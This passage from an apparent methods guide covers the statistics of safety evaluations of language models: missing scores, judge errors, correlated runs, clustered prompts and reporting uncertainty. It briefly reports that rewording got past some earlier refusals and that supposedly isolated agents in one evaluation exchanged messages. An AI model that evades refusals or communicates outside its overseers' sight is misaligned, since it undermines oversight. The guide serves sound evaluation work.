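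For prompts that ran only at baseline, the evaluator has to assume that an odds ratio estimated on other prompts also applies, and baseline runs can't test this assumption. If the evaluator chose the baseline-only prompts at random, the assumption is unnecessary, because the average effect on the other prompts is a fair estimate for these. The odds ratio is useful mainly when the baseline-only prompts have different baseline failure rates from the others but should respond similarly to the intervention. This might be true of harder requests on the same topic, but it is doubtful for a new topic, particularly if the intervention is a filter that recognizes specific subjects.

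A weaker assumption may be easier to defend. Suppose the team assumes only that each prompt's odds ratio is between 0.1 and 0.5, and may differ across prompts. With two baseline runs, the average failure rate under the intervention would then be between 11.3% and 38.3%. This range is about four times as wide as the one for a known odds ratio of 0.25, but it still implies that the intervention would lower the average failure rate on these prompts by at least 11 points.

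## How do missing scores and judge errors widen the answer?

The analysis so far assumes that every run has a score and every score is correct. In real tests, some scores are missing because runs time out, responses hit the length limit, or the judge returns "unclear". The judge also gets some of its other verdicts wrong. Adding prompts and runs fixes neither problem, because the share of missing scores and the judge's error rates stay the same as the test grows. Either problem can therefore leave the average effect only partially identified.

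### Runs without a score

A run without a score either failed or didn't, so an evaluator can bound an arm's failure rate by counting all its missing runs as passes and then as failures. Let f be the share of all runs in an arm that the judge scored as failures, and m the share with no score. The true rate is between f and f + m. With 0 for baseline and 1 for the intervention, the average effect is lowest if every missing intervention run passed and every missing baseline run failed, and highest in the opposite case:

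lowest: f1 − f0 − m0

highest: f1 − f0 + m1.

The width of this range is m0 + m1, the two missing shares added together.

Suppose 2% of the baseline runs and 10% of the intervention runs in the invented data have no score, and scored failures make up 49% of all baseline runs and 22% of all intervention runs. The average effect is between −29 and −17 points. To get a confidence interval, the evaluator fills in the missing scores to produce each extreme, computes the paired differences, and widens the range for sampling error as before.

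The worst case comes from filling in the missing runs as failures in one arm and successes in the other. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* contains an example, although it compares two sets of prompts instead of two arms. A small model received 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in an unusual character format, and it mostly repeated the request in 67 of its responses to the harmful ones and 74 of its responses to the harmless ones. The refusal rate was higher on the harmful requests by 17 points if these responses counted as refusals and by 24 if they didn't. But the difference could be anywhere from −50 points, if they counted as refusals only in the harmless set, to +91, if they counted only in the harmful set, so the closeness of 17 and 24 doesn't show that the result is stable. Dropping the responses gave a difference of 69 points.

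Sometimes the definition of failure determines how to score a missing result. A timeout on a harmful request gives the user nothing harmful, but on a harmless request it leaves them without an answer. Truncated responses are harder to score because the part before the cut may already be harmful. A person can read those and the "unclear" ones. Rerunning a prompt until a response finishes in time doesn't help, because it replaces a long response with a new one that happened to be short.

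### Why dropping missing runs misleads

Many evaluators drop the missing runs and compute the failure rate from the rest. This is safe if the missing runs on each prompt fail as often as the scored ones. If they don't, and the intervention changes how often runs go missing, dropping them can make the intervention appear to change the failure rate when it doesn't.

For example, a hypothetical intervention might leave every prompt's failure probability unchanged but make answers longer, so that a fifth of the failing runs hit the length limit. If the evaluator drops these runs, the average failure rate appears to fall from 50.0% to 45.8%. With 300 prompts and five runs per arm, the 95% interval would run from about −7.4 to −1.0 points, which excludes the true effect of zero, while the worst-case range of −10 to 0 includes it.

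Judges also decline to give verdicts, more often on some kinds of items than others. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests whether models respect human rights, one judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked verdicts on responses that violated them. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges on four tasks. Claude Sonnet declined 24.7% of the requests to choose the more relevant of two passages and none of the requests on the other three tasks. Another 22.4% of its outputs on the passage task were unreadable.

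A second judge can score responses that the first judge could not. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, labelled refusals in chat logs with GPT-5.4 mini and used an open model, WildGuard, wherever OpenAI's content filter rejected the request. Together the judges covered about 99% of conversations, but they disagreed on 11% of the responses that both had labelled. If the filter blocks more responses in one arm, the second judge will score more of that arm, and the arms will have different error rates.

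### How judge errors change a failure rate

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it scores a true failure as a failure. Its specificity is the probability that it scores a true pass as a pass. If p is the true failure rate, the judge reports failures in a share

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the failures it catches and the second is its false alarms. Rearranging gives

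observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × p, where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

J, or Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. If the judge has the same error rates on both arms, the false-alarm term cancels when the evaluator subtracts one arm's rate from the other's, and the observed difference is J times the true one. If J is also positive, judge errors shrink the difference but can't reverse it.

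Suppose the judge reports failures in 30% of baseline runs and 25% of intervention runs. Its sensitivity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its specificity is between 0.90 and 0.98, so J, their sum minus 1, is between 0.75 and 0.93. If the judge's error rates are the same in both conditions, the true effect is −5 percentage points divided by J, which is between −6.7 and −5.4 points.

If the error rates may differ between the arms, the evaluator has to correct each arm separately:

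p = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/J.

The true baseline rate is then between 23.5% and 33.7%, and the true rate with the intervention is between 17.6% and 27.7%. The effect could be anywhere from −16.1 to +4.2 points, so even its sign is uncertain. Assuming that the judge errs equally in both arms narrows this 20-point range to little more than one point.

False alarms distort the observed failure rate most when failures are rare. If a model fails in 0.2% of runs and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the observed rate is 1.2%. In 1,500 runs, the judge would report 18 failures, of which about 15 would be false. A person can read all 18 with little effort and remove the false alarms, but this doesn't find the failures that the judge missed.

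### Why the arms may have different error rates

Safety interventions often change how a model refuses as well as how frequently. Under a new system prompt, a model that used to say "I can't help with that" might instead write a sympathetic paragraph that offers general information and never states a refusal, which a judge may mistake for an answer.

On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a failure, the judge would miss more failures. Suppose the true failure rate stays at 30% and specificity at 0.95, but the new style lowers sensitivity from 0.95 to 0.70. The observed rate falls by 7.5 points, from 32.0% to 24.5%, even though the true rate is unchanged. On harmful prompts, where a refusal is a pass, the same confusion lowers specificity and makes the intervention look worse than it is.

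A judge's error rates can also differ between the baseline and the intervention because failures are harder to catch on some prompts than on others. Suppose a judge catches 95% of failures in the first two groups of the invented data but only 80% in the group that usually fails. The intervention removes a smaller share of failures in that group than in the others, so the group's share of all failures rises from 53% at baseline to 66% with the intervention. The judge's overall sensitivity therefore falls from 0.87 to 0.85, even though its sensitivity within each group is unchanged.

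### How large are the errors?

Judges recognize plain refusals well. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026), a judge that sorted answers into refusals and invented facts matched human labels on all 200 responses checked. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of coding models, reports 94% agreement between the judge and human labels on 138 responses, and the judge found every refusal. The 94% may be slightly too high, because the human labellers rechecked only the responses where they disagreed with the judge.

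Finer distinctions are harder for judges to make. Two reviewers checked 200 verdicts for *Blind Refusal* (2026). Cohen's kappa was 0.89 and 0.93 on whether a response helped, deflected or refused outright, but only 0.50 to 0.59 on judgments of engagement and harm, both of which the judge found too often. These distinctions matter because refusals vary a lot in form. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) needed a taxonomy with several layers to describe them, and its judge's agreement with people ranged from moderate to high depending on the feature.

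Some judges measure the wrong thing. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tested a judge that was meant to detect successful jailbreaks but in practice detected whether the model had answered. It reported success on 61% to 70% of responses to harmless requests that involved no attack.

A judge with a high overall agreement rate can still make more errors in one condition than another, or more errors of one type. The main judge in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) agreed with the human consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses, but greatly overstated the rate of harmful answers in one control condition. In *UDHRBench*, a judge called Fanar missed about 14 violations for every false alarm under one set of instructions and 20 under another. Adding worked examples to the instructions reduced the ratio to about five. Evaluators should therefore use the same judge and instructions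 for both arms, and report sensitivity and specificity separately.

Estimating a judge's sensitivity takes more labels than it may seem, because only the responses that are failures count toward it. If people label 200 responses and find 20 failures, and the judge caught 18 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 97%.

### Does agreement among judges reveal the truth?

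Many evaluators use several judges instead of collecting human labels, and treat agreement among the judges as evidence of accuracy. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reports that refusal studies usually combine a panel of judges from different companies, a voting rule such as three out of five, and a statistic for how well the judges agree.

In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (June 2026), Chen, Rambachan and Tamer prove that agreement alone provides no information about the true failure rate unless the judges' errors are restricted in some way. Suppose three judges agree on every response and call 25% of them failures. They would give the same verdicts if the true rate were 25%, or if it were 40% and all three missed the same politely worded 15% of responses. The verdicts could also be unrelated to the truth, in which case the true rate could be anything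 from 0% to 100%.

Even if we assume that true failures get at least as many failure votes as true passes, the judges could still be uninformative, because the two could get equally many. Chen and colleagues show that unless something rules out uninformative judges, any procedure that always gives a valid 95% interval must return the full range from 0% to 100% at least 90% of the time.

Older methods, which go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979, avoid this by assuming that judges err independently once the true label is fixed. Any agreement beyond chance must then come from the true label, and with enough judges, we can estimate each judge's accuracy from the pattern of agreement. But language models have much in common, including training data and methods, so their errors may not be independent.

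Judges' errors overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. When they accounted for shared errors, up to 28% of their comparisons between systems lost statistical significance. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.39, with nine judges providing as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on about 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

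Asking one judge repeatedly is no better. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet twice to rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, it gave the same rating 99% of the time. It matched the experts' rating only 45.2% of the time, the highest agreement with the experts among the 25 judges.

Calibration against human labels breaks the deadlock. If sensitivity is at least a and specificity at least b, Chen and colleagues show that the true rate must be between

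(observed rate + b − 1)/b and (observed rate)/a,

however the judges' errors are related. They apply this to 1,000 responses, 65.0% of which experts had labelled toxic. GPT-4 flagged 56.2%, with a sensitivity of 0.795 and a specificity of 0.871, which puts the true rate between 49.7% and 70.7%. Allowing for sampling error in the two accuracy figures widens this to 46.8% to 74.4%.

Two weaker judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2, didn't narrow the range. Recording only how many votes each response got, and not which judge cast them, nearly doubled the width of the range, which then ran from 34.8% to 73.1%. Evaluators who use a panel should therefore save every judge's verdict. These judges are old models, but the bounds apply to any judge.

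### Correcting the scores with human labels

The formula that corrects each arm separately is known as the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from human labels and include the uncertainty of both in the interval. Let M1 be the number of true failures among the labelled responses and M0 the number of true passes. The variance of the corrected rate is

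[V + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/M1 + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/M0]/J²,

where V is the sampling variance of the observed rate. More runs shrink only V. In one of their examples, even an unlimited test set needs about 200 human labels to get an interval narrower than 10 points.

Sharing one set of labels between the arms narrows the interval, but almost entirely because it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both arms. In the example with observed rates of 30% and 25%, suppose that 100 labelled failures and 100 labelled passes give a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.94. The corrected effect is −6.0 points. With unlimited runs, the 95% interval is −6.5 to −5.4 if both arms share these labels, and −12.3 to +0.4 if each arm has its own set of 200 with the same results.

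Prediction-powered inference doesn't need constant error rates. People label a random sample of the runs in each arm, and the estimate for that arm is

human failure rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all runs − judge's rate in the sample).

A refined version, PPI++, chooses the weight λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A poor judge gets a weight near zero, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In the same example, 200 randomly sampled human labels per arm would give an interval of ±4.9 points, compared with ±8.5 points using the human labels alone.

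*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared these methods on real data with known answers. Mistral Large judged two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives the estimated difference in their accuracy, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology (truth: +4.8) | Mathematics (truth: +0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
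| Rogan-Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++ | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made a wrong answer much worse because it divides the distortion from unequal errors by J, which was small: 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's. Even PPI++ overstated the difference, although it got the sign right. Few refusal judges are likely to be this bad, but the shared correction can also mislead with better ones. In mathematics, J was 0.52 for one model and 0.40 for the other, and the interval for the difference in J included zero, yet the corrected results still showed a clear difference between two nearly equal models. Fiedler therefore treats J and its difference between models only as warning signs, since acceptable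 values do not show that a comparison is sound.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues prefer the Rogan-Gladen estimator because it stays valid when the labelled responses come from a different mix than the test, whereas prediction-powered inference can become biased. This advantage holds only if the judge's error rates depend solely on whether a response is truly a failure. A safety intervention that changes the style of refusals will probably violate that assumption. An evaluator who controls the test can also avoid the mismatch by drawing the labelled runs at random from both arms, so PPI++ with separate labels for each arm is the better default for comparing them.

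The human raters shouldn't know which arm a response came from or how the judge scored it, but they will still make errors. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, human raters agreed with each other on only 89.0% of responses when deciding whether the model had complied. If a new style of refusal confuses both the raters and the judge, the raters' labels can't fully correct the judge's errors.

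## When are repeated runs not independent?

Two runs of the same prompt have the same outcome more often than runs of two different prompts, because they share a baseline failure rate. They can still be conditionally independent, which requires only that one run's outcome doesn't help predict the next once the prompt is fixed. A prompt that fails 80% of the time will fail in all five of its runs about a third of the time, even if the runs are conditionally independent.

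Pooling the runs ignores the shared baseline and so gives the wrong interval, but reducing each prompt to one paired difference solves the problem.

Other kinds of dependence can still cause problems after pairing. Runs may copy one another, one event may affect the results on many prompts, or some prompts may be near-duplicates.

### Runs that copy or influence each other

Evaluation software often saves responses and reuses them to cut costs. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), normally reuses a saved response only for the same repeat of the same prompt, so five repeats still produce five separate responses. But UK AISI's *Caching* page describes a setting that can make all repeats of a prompt return the same text. When caching is on, saved responses last a week by default, so someone who reruns a test the next day to check its stability may get the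 same responses again and see identical results.

The evaluation tool lmms-eval has a stricter rule and never saves responses generated at a temperature above 0, according to *Response Cache* in its documentation. Providers' own prompt caches are usually harmless, because they save the processing of the input and the model still generates a new response.

Resetting the random seed to the same value before every run has the same effect as reusing a saved response. Agents can also influence each other through shared memory or a shared workspace, for example if one run leaves behind a script that the next run finds and uses. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI evaluation had exchanged messages.

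Let r be the correlation between two runs of the same prompt in the same arm that remains once the prompt's failure probability is fixed. K runs then give as much information about that prompt as

K/(1 + (K − 1)r)

independent runs. Five runs with r = 0.5 count as 1.7, and fifty count as 1.96. No number of runs can count as more than 1/r, which is two in this case.

The new-prompts interval remains valid when runs are linked because it uses the observed spread of the paired differences, which already includes any extra noise from the linked runs. In the invented data, an r of 0.5 in both arms would raise the standard error of the average effect from 1.58 to 2.66 points, and the usual formula would correctly give the larger figure.

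The tested-prompts interval fails because it estimates noise from how much a prompt's runs disagree. Linked runs disagree less, which lowers the estimate even though the true error of their average is higher. The table shows the result for five runs per prompt.

| r | Five runs count as | True standard error divided by the reported one | Coverage of a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 1.00 | 95% |
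| 0.05 | 4.2 | 1.12 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 1.25 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 1.50 | 81% |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.45 | 58% |

Linked runs also make the intervention's effects seem to vary more across prompts than they do. The estimate of B, the variance of the per-prompt effects, goes up by r × W, where W is the within-prompt variance summed over the two arms. With r = 0.5, the estimated standard deviation of the effects in the invented data would be 42 points, when the true figure is 7.5.

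The moment bounds are also wrong. With two runs per prompt and r = 0.5, they would put the chance of at least one failure in ten independent attempts under the intervention between 36.5% and 72.1%, but the true chance is 78.2%. If every run is a copy of the first, every baseline failure rate looks like 0 or 1. The evaluator would conclude that 74.7% of the prompts never fail under the intervention, when all of them can.

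Copied responses are easy to find by comparing the text, since long responses at a temperature above 0 rarely match word for word. Subtler links are harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues found that pass rates differed across the five run labels by at most 0.8 points with one prompt template and 1.4 with the other. On problems with mixed results, runs with adjacent labels agreed no more often than other pairs (49.7% against 51.9%). But all the runs for a given model and template came from one batch job, and the labels didn't reflect the provider's processing order. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, these checks cannot detect drift during the job or a link that is the same for all five runs.

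Runs of the same prompt can agree because they are linked or because the prompt's baseline failure rate is close to 0% or 100%. You can't tell which from one session's scores, but you can by adding a second session that starts with an empty cache and a clean workspace. In the invented data, two independent baseline runs of a prompt agree 62% of the time. If r is 0.5 within a session, runs would agree 81% of the time within each session but still 62% of the time between sessions.

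### Why temperature 0 is no cure

Setting the temperature to 0 removes the random draw, which may make repeated runs seem unnecessary, but it also changes the failure rates. In Miller's example of a true-or-false test, the chances of a correct answer are spread evenly across questions between one third and 1. The average score is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature 0.

Setting the temperature to 0 can also change the average effect. Suppose each verdict in the invented data depended on a single token. At temperature 0, prompts with a failure probability below 50% would never fail and those above it would always fail. If prompts at exactly 50% went either way equally often, the average failure rate would fall from 50.0% to 16.7%, a measured effect of −33.3 points, compared with −24.7 at the original temperature.

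Repeating runs at temperature 0 doesn't reveal how close a verdict was. A prompt where refusal is only slightly more likely than compliance can produce the same refusal five times in a row, just like a prompt where compliance is almost impossible.

The variation that remains at temperature 0 isn't independent across runs. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that it often depends on which batch a request lands in. Batches depend on how busy the server is, so runs sent at the same moment may share conditions that would be different at night.

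Hardware and software settings can also affect results. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested four small open models at temperature 0 under 12 runtime configurations, and the standard deviation of their accuracy across configurations reached about nine percentage points. One of the five benchmarks had only 30 problems, so a few changed answers could move its score a lot. Still, an evaluator who ran the baseline on one type of chip and the intervention on another could mistake this variation for an effect of the intervention.

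Raising the temperature doesn't remove these numerical differences. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that they hardly change token probabilities near 0 or 1 but can noticeably change those between 0.2 and 0.8. Evaluators should therefore test at the temperature the deployed system will use and run both arms on the same hardware and software.

### Shocks that affect many prompts

A provider might update its model halfway through a test, or a fine-tune might happen to come from an unusually good training run. Either would shift the results on many prompts at once. If S is the standard deviation of the shift in the average effect, the variance for new prompts becomes

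S² + (B + W/K)/n.

Adding prompts or runs shrinks only the second term. Suppose S is 3 points in the invented data. With 300 prompts, the usual formula would still give a standard error of about 1.58 points instead of the correct 3.39, and its 95% interval would contain the true effect only 64% of the time. With 3,000 prompts, coverage would fall to 25%, because the interval would become much narrower while the correct standard error would barely change.

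*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports this pattern in 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better response. Three judge models each scored every comparison using five versions of the judging instructions. Messing treated the average over all 15 combinations as the correct answer and checked how often an ordinary 95% interval from one judge using one version contained it. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but fell to 78% with 2,000.

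In a safety test, the choice of judge mattered even more. Messing had three judges score 141 responses from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. Differences between the judges' average scores accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreements about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions would roughly halve the standard error at nine times the original cost. Increasing to five versions and eight repeats would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

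These figures probably overstate the problem for a paired safety test, because they describe the error in a single score. A judge that is equally strict in both arms has little effect on the difference between them. The problem arises mainly when the judge applies a different standard to each arm, as in the earlier example of an intervention that changes how a model refuses.

Messing's analysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks for AI agents, is closer to a comparison of two arms. It covers 17 models run under six harnesses, the software that gives an agent its instructions and tools. Some models did better with one harness than their overall level would suggest, and the standard deviation of these model-specific shifts was 3.5 points. If the shifts are independent, the gap between two models would typically move by about 5 points from one harness to another. The leaderboard's intervals,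 which account only for repeated runs, separated four of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while Messing's wider intervals separated none.

Whether to count variation between harnesses as error depends on the claim. A developer who will deploy only one harness can treat the harness as fixed. Anyone claiming that a safeguard works with agents in general has to count the variation as error.

Providers' undisclosed updates are harder to control. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model services every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them. Two providers declined to give details about suspected changes, though one said it makes changes regularly. Almost all the suspected changes affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same because their weights are published.

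An evaluator can watch for model updates by rerunning a small set of prompts throughout the test. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares two samples of responses to see whether they could come from the same distribution. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reduces the cost about thirtyfold by using only inputs whose responses change sharply after a tiny change to the model. Its method doesn't need token probabilities, which many services don't provide. Choosing a specific model version also helps, since a general name can point to a newer version after an update.

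Results may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave one physics task to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours for about three months. Daily and weekly patterns explained about 20% of the variance of the average scores. The fitted pattern combined six waves, each of which moved the score by about 1.5 points in either direction, and its highest and lowest points were about 14 points apart on a 100-point scale. They found no long-term drift.

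Tschisgale and Wulff's evidence for a daily pattern is limited because it comes from one task and an older model, and server load is only a possible explanation. The strongest daily components had periods of about 21 and 31 hours, not 24, which they attribute to a daily pattern that changes over the week. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) ran GPT-4.1 on a data-analysis task over five days and found fairly stable averages, though five days is too short to rule out modest swings. Even with this uncertainty, doing all the baseline runs in the morning and all the intervention runs at night is an avoidable risk.

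An evaluator can measure how much a fine-tune's effect varies between training runs only by training the model more than once. Suppose three training runs give average effects of −20, −25 and −29 points on the same prompts. The mean is −24.7, with a standard error of 2.6. With only three values, the multiplier from Student's t distribution is 4.30, so the 95% interval runs from −35.9 to −13.5. An interval based on one of these models could be much narrower, but it would describe only that model. It would be enough for a developer planning to release that exact model, but not for a claim about the training method.

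### Related prompts

Test sets often contain several versions of the same request, such as paraphrases or translations. These prompts tend to have similar baselines and effects, so they provide less information about new requests than the same number of unrelated prompts. If the comparison concerns only the tested prompts, their similarity doesn't matter, because their failure probabilities are fixed.

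For new prompts, the solution is a clustered standard error, where a cluster is a group of related prompts. Subtract the average effect from each paired difference, add up the results within each cluster, and square each total. The standard error is

√(sum of the squared totals)/n.

If the prompts in a cluster all deviate in the same direction, their deviations add up to a large total, which raises the standard error. If each cluster contains only one prompt, the formula reduces to the ordinary standard error formula. The clusters must be independent of each other. If there are few of them, the evaluator should also use a multiplier from the t distribution.

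The correction can be large. Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for the scores of Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times as large as the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which translates each mathematics question into several languages. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 1.10 times as large. DROP was therefore about as precise as a test with a ninth as many unrelated questions.

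Miller's ratios are for single scores. A difference between two arms may need less correction, because pairing removes much of the variation that related prompts share. Suppose the 300 invented prompts were 60 requests with five paraphrases each, and all the paraphrases of a request had the same failure probabilities. The table gives the standard errors in percentage points for new requests, with five runs per prompt.

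| Quantity | Ordinary | Clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline failure rate | 1.81 | 3.36 |
| Average effect of the original intervention | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| Average effect of the filter | 2.23 | 4.16 |

The hypothetical filter in this example either recognizes all five paraphrases of a request or misses all five, so the test provides only 60 independent observations of whether the filter works. The original intervention affects all requests similarly, so clustering hardly matters for it.

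If the prompts have no group labels, the evaluator can look for groups in their text. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. They then measured how much the prompts cluster, on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and 1 means tightly clustered. All 15 sets they checked scored above 0.6. The categories of HarmBench scored 0.61 to 0.66, and sets of attack prompts from the security tool Garak scored 0.73 to 0.88.

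Llewellyn and colleagues use a statistical model that treats the number of clusters as unknown, gives all prompts in a cluster the same success probability, and weights clusters equally when averaging. They tested it on four sets of Garak attacks against two small models. It predicted unseen results better than methods that ignored the clusters, and its results suggested that the usual analysis overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

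This model suits the tested-prompts target, but it isn't a substitute for a clustered standard error. On one set of attacks, the ordinary method estimated a success rate of 31%, with an interval from 22% to 40%. The new model gave 26%, with an interval from 24% to 28%, and a version that used human labels for the clusters gave 20%. The new model's interval is narrower, even though it assumes fewer independent prompts, because it accounts for uncertainty about the clusters in the test but not about which clusters were included. Weighting clusters equally also changes the quantity being estimated, since a request with 25 paraphrases counts as much as one with a single version.

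The assumption that all prompts in a cluster have the same success probability is doubtful for refusals. In Heverin's experiment, rewording got past an earlier refusal for about three requests in ten. For a paired safety test, it is better to use embeddings to form the clusters, check some of them by hand and then calculate the clustered standard error from the paired differences.

### Stopping when a prompt fails

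Some evaluators save money by running each prompt until it fails or reaches five runs. The runs may be independent, but their number now depends on the results, so the share of runs that fail is a biased estimate. For a prompt that fails half the time, the expected share is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.125 × 1/3 + 0.0625 × 1/4 + 0.03125 × 1/5 = 0.69.

An early failure ends the test with a high share, and the evaluator never collects the later passes that would have lowered it.

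In the invented data, this rule would raise the average baseline rate from 50.0% to 64.9% and the rate with the intervention from 25.3% to 39.3%. The estimated effect would be −25.6 points, close to the correct −24.7, but only because the two biases happen to be similar in size. When failures are rare, the rule multiplies each rate by almost 2.3. If the intervention lowered every prompt's failure rate from 2% to 1%, the estimated effect would be −2.2 points instead of −1.0.

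Dividing all failures by all runs would still bias the baseline estimate, giving 40.3%, because prompts that seldom fail get more runs and therefore more weight. The failure rate on each prompt's first run and the share of prompts that fail at least once in five runs remain unbiased. An evaluator who needs the average effect should use only the first runs or, better, set the number of runs in advance.

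Stopping the whole test early can also produce false positives. If an evaluator analyses the results after each of five equal batches and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, an intervention with no effect will appear to have one about 14% of the time. Using the results to decide which arm a prompt runs in is also risky because, as Bonhomme and colleagues showed, the data may then not determine even a common odds ratio.

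### Designing the test to reveal dependence

Evaluators can prevent many of these problems by sending each prompt's baseline and intervention runs close together, in random order, rather than finishing the baseline first. An update or a busy server will then affect both arms about equally. If they also record the time and model version of each run, they can look for drift later.

Spreading the runs over several days also shows how much the effect varies from day to day. With one run per prompt per arm on each of five days, the evaluator gets five estimates of the average effect. In the invented data, run noise alone would give these estimates a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. A much larger spread suggests a shock that affected the arms differently. In that case, the evaluator should compute the interval from the five daily estimates, with a multiplier of 2.78.

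A small spread is only weak evidence that there was no shock. A test at the 5% level would find extra variation only if the observed standard deviation were above 5.2 points. If the true effect varied between days with a standard deviation of 3 points, the test would detect this only about a quarter of the time. The same limitation applies when comparing a few judges or training runs.

When links between runs of the same prompt can't be measured directly, the scores still limit how strong they could be. Linked runs inflate the estimate of B by r × W, and the true B can't be negative. If r is the same in both arms and the arms don't influence each other, it can't exceed

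estimated B/(estimated B + estimated W).

In the invented data this limit is 0.016, or roughly 0.05 after allowing for sampling error. For the filter it is about 0.25, because we can't tell from the scores whether the large differences between prompts come from the filter or from linked runs. The new-prompts interval is safe for the tested prompts in both cases because it includes all the noise in the paired differences, so it can only err by being too wide.

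For quantities that depend on the moments, the evaluator can repeat the calculation over a plausible range of r. With two runs per prompt, the average squared failure probability is

(share of prompts that fail both runs − r × average failure rate)/(1 − r).

With the intervention, 9.8% of the invented prompts fail both runs. If r is zero, the chance of at least one failure in ten attempts is between 64.9% and 90.8%. The upper end rises to 93.0% if r can be anything from 0 to 0.1, and to 94.6% if r has no upper limit. The lower end stays the same, because linked runs make the chance of a failure over repeated attempts look lower than it is.

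## How should the result be written up?

Papers on refusal training in 2026 differ widely in how much uncertainty they report. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained the small open model Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political manipulation. These refusals rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, but refusals of safe prompts from the XSTest collection also rose, from 2.00% to 74.00%. The abstract reports every rate to two decimal places without an interval, and the training used a single random seed.

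In a separate comparison, a different source of harmless training examples lowered refusals of safe prompts from 15.20% (38 of 250) to 5.20% (13 of 250). Readers can work out roughly how precise this difference is. If all 13 prompts were among the original 38, the 95% interval would be −10.0 ± 3.7 points, and if none were, it would be −10.0 ± 5.5 points. The fall is clear in both cases, at least for these two trained models. The two rates don't show how much a second training run would have changed them.

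The interval Latif and colleagues gave for their fine-tune covers the choice of prompts and the randomness of the runs, but not variation between training runs.

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) trained Gemma 4 12B five times on each of two sets of preference labels, which mark the better of two responses. One set came from written rules and the other from a judge model. On 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the model's refusal rate was 5.11 percentage points lower with the rule-based labels than with the judge's labels (95% interval for the difference, −5.53 to −4.69).

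That interval reflects only the variation between training runs. Lyu and Rahmani state that the similar intervals in their main evaluation exclude uncertainty from the choice of test prompts, the selection of training data and transfer to other models. If the same prompts had changed in every training run, an interval for new prompts would extend at least 1.2 points to each side, about three times as far as the published interval.

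*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding* (2026) describes a preregistered study, in which the author published the hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. The author collected 62,808 scored observations from six models, with and without scaffolds (programs that organize a task into several model calls), and repeated the analysis under 384 combinations of reasonable choices. The author also reported that three of the five directional predictions were wrong.

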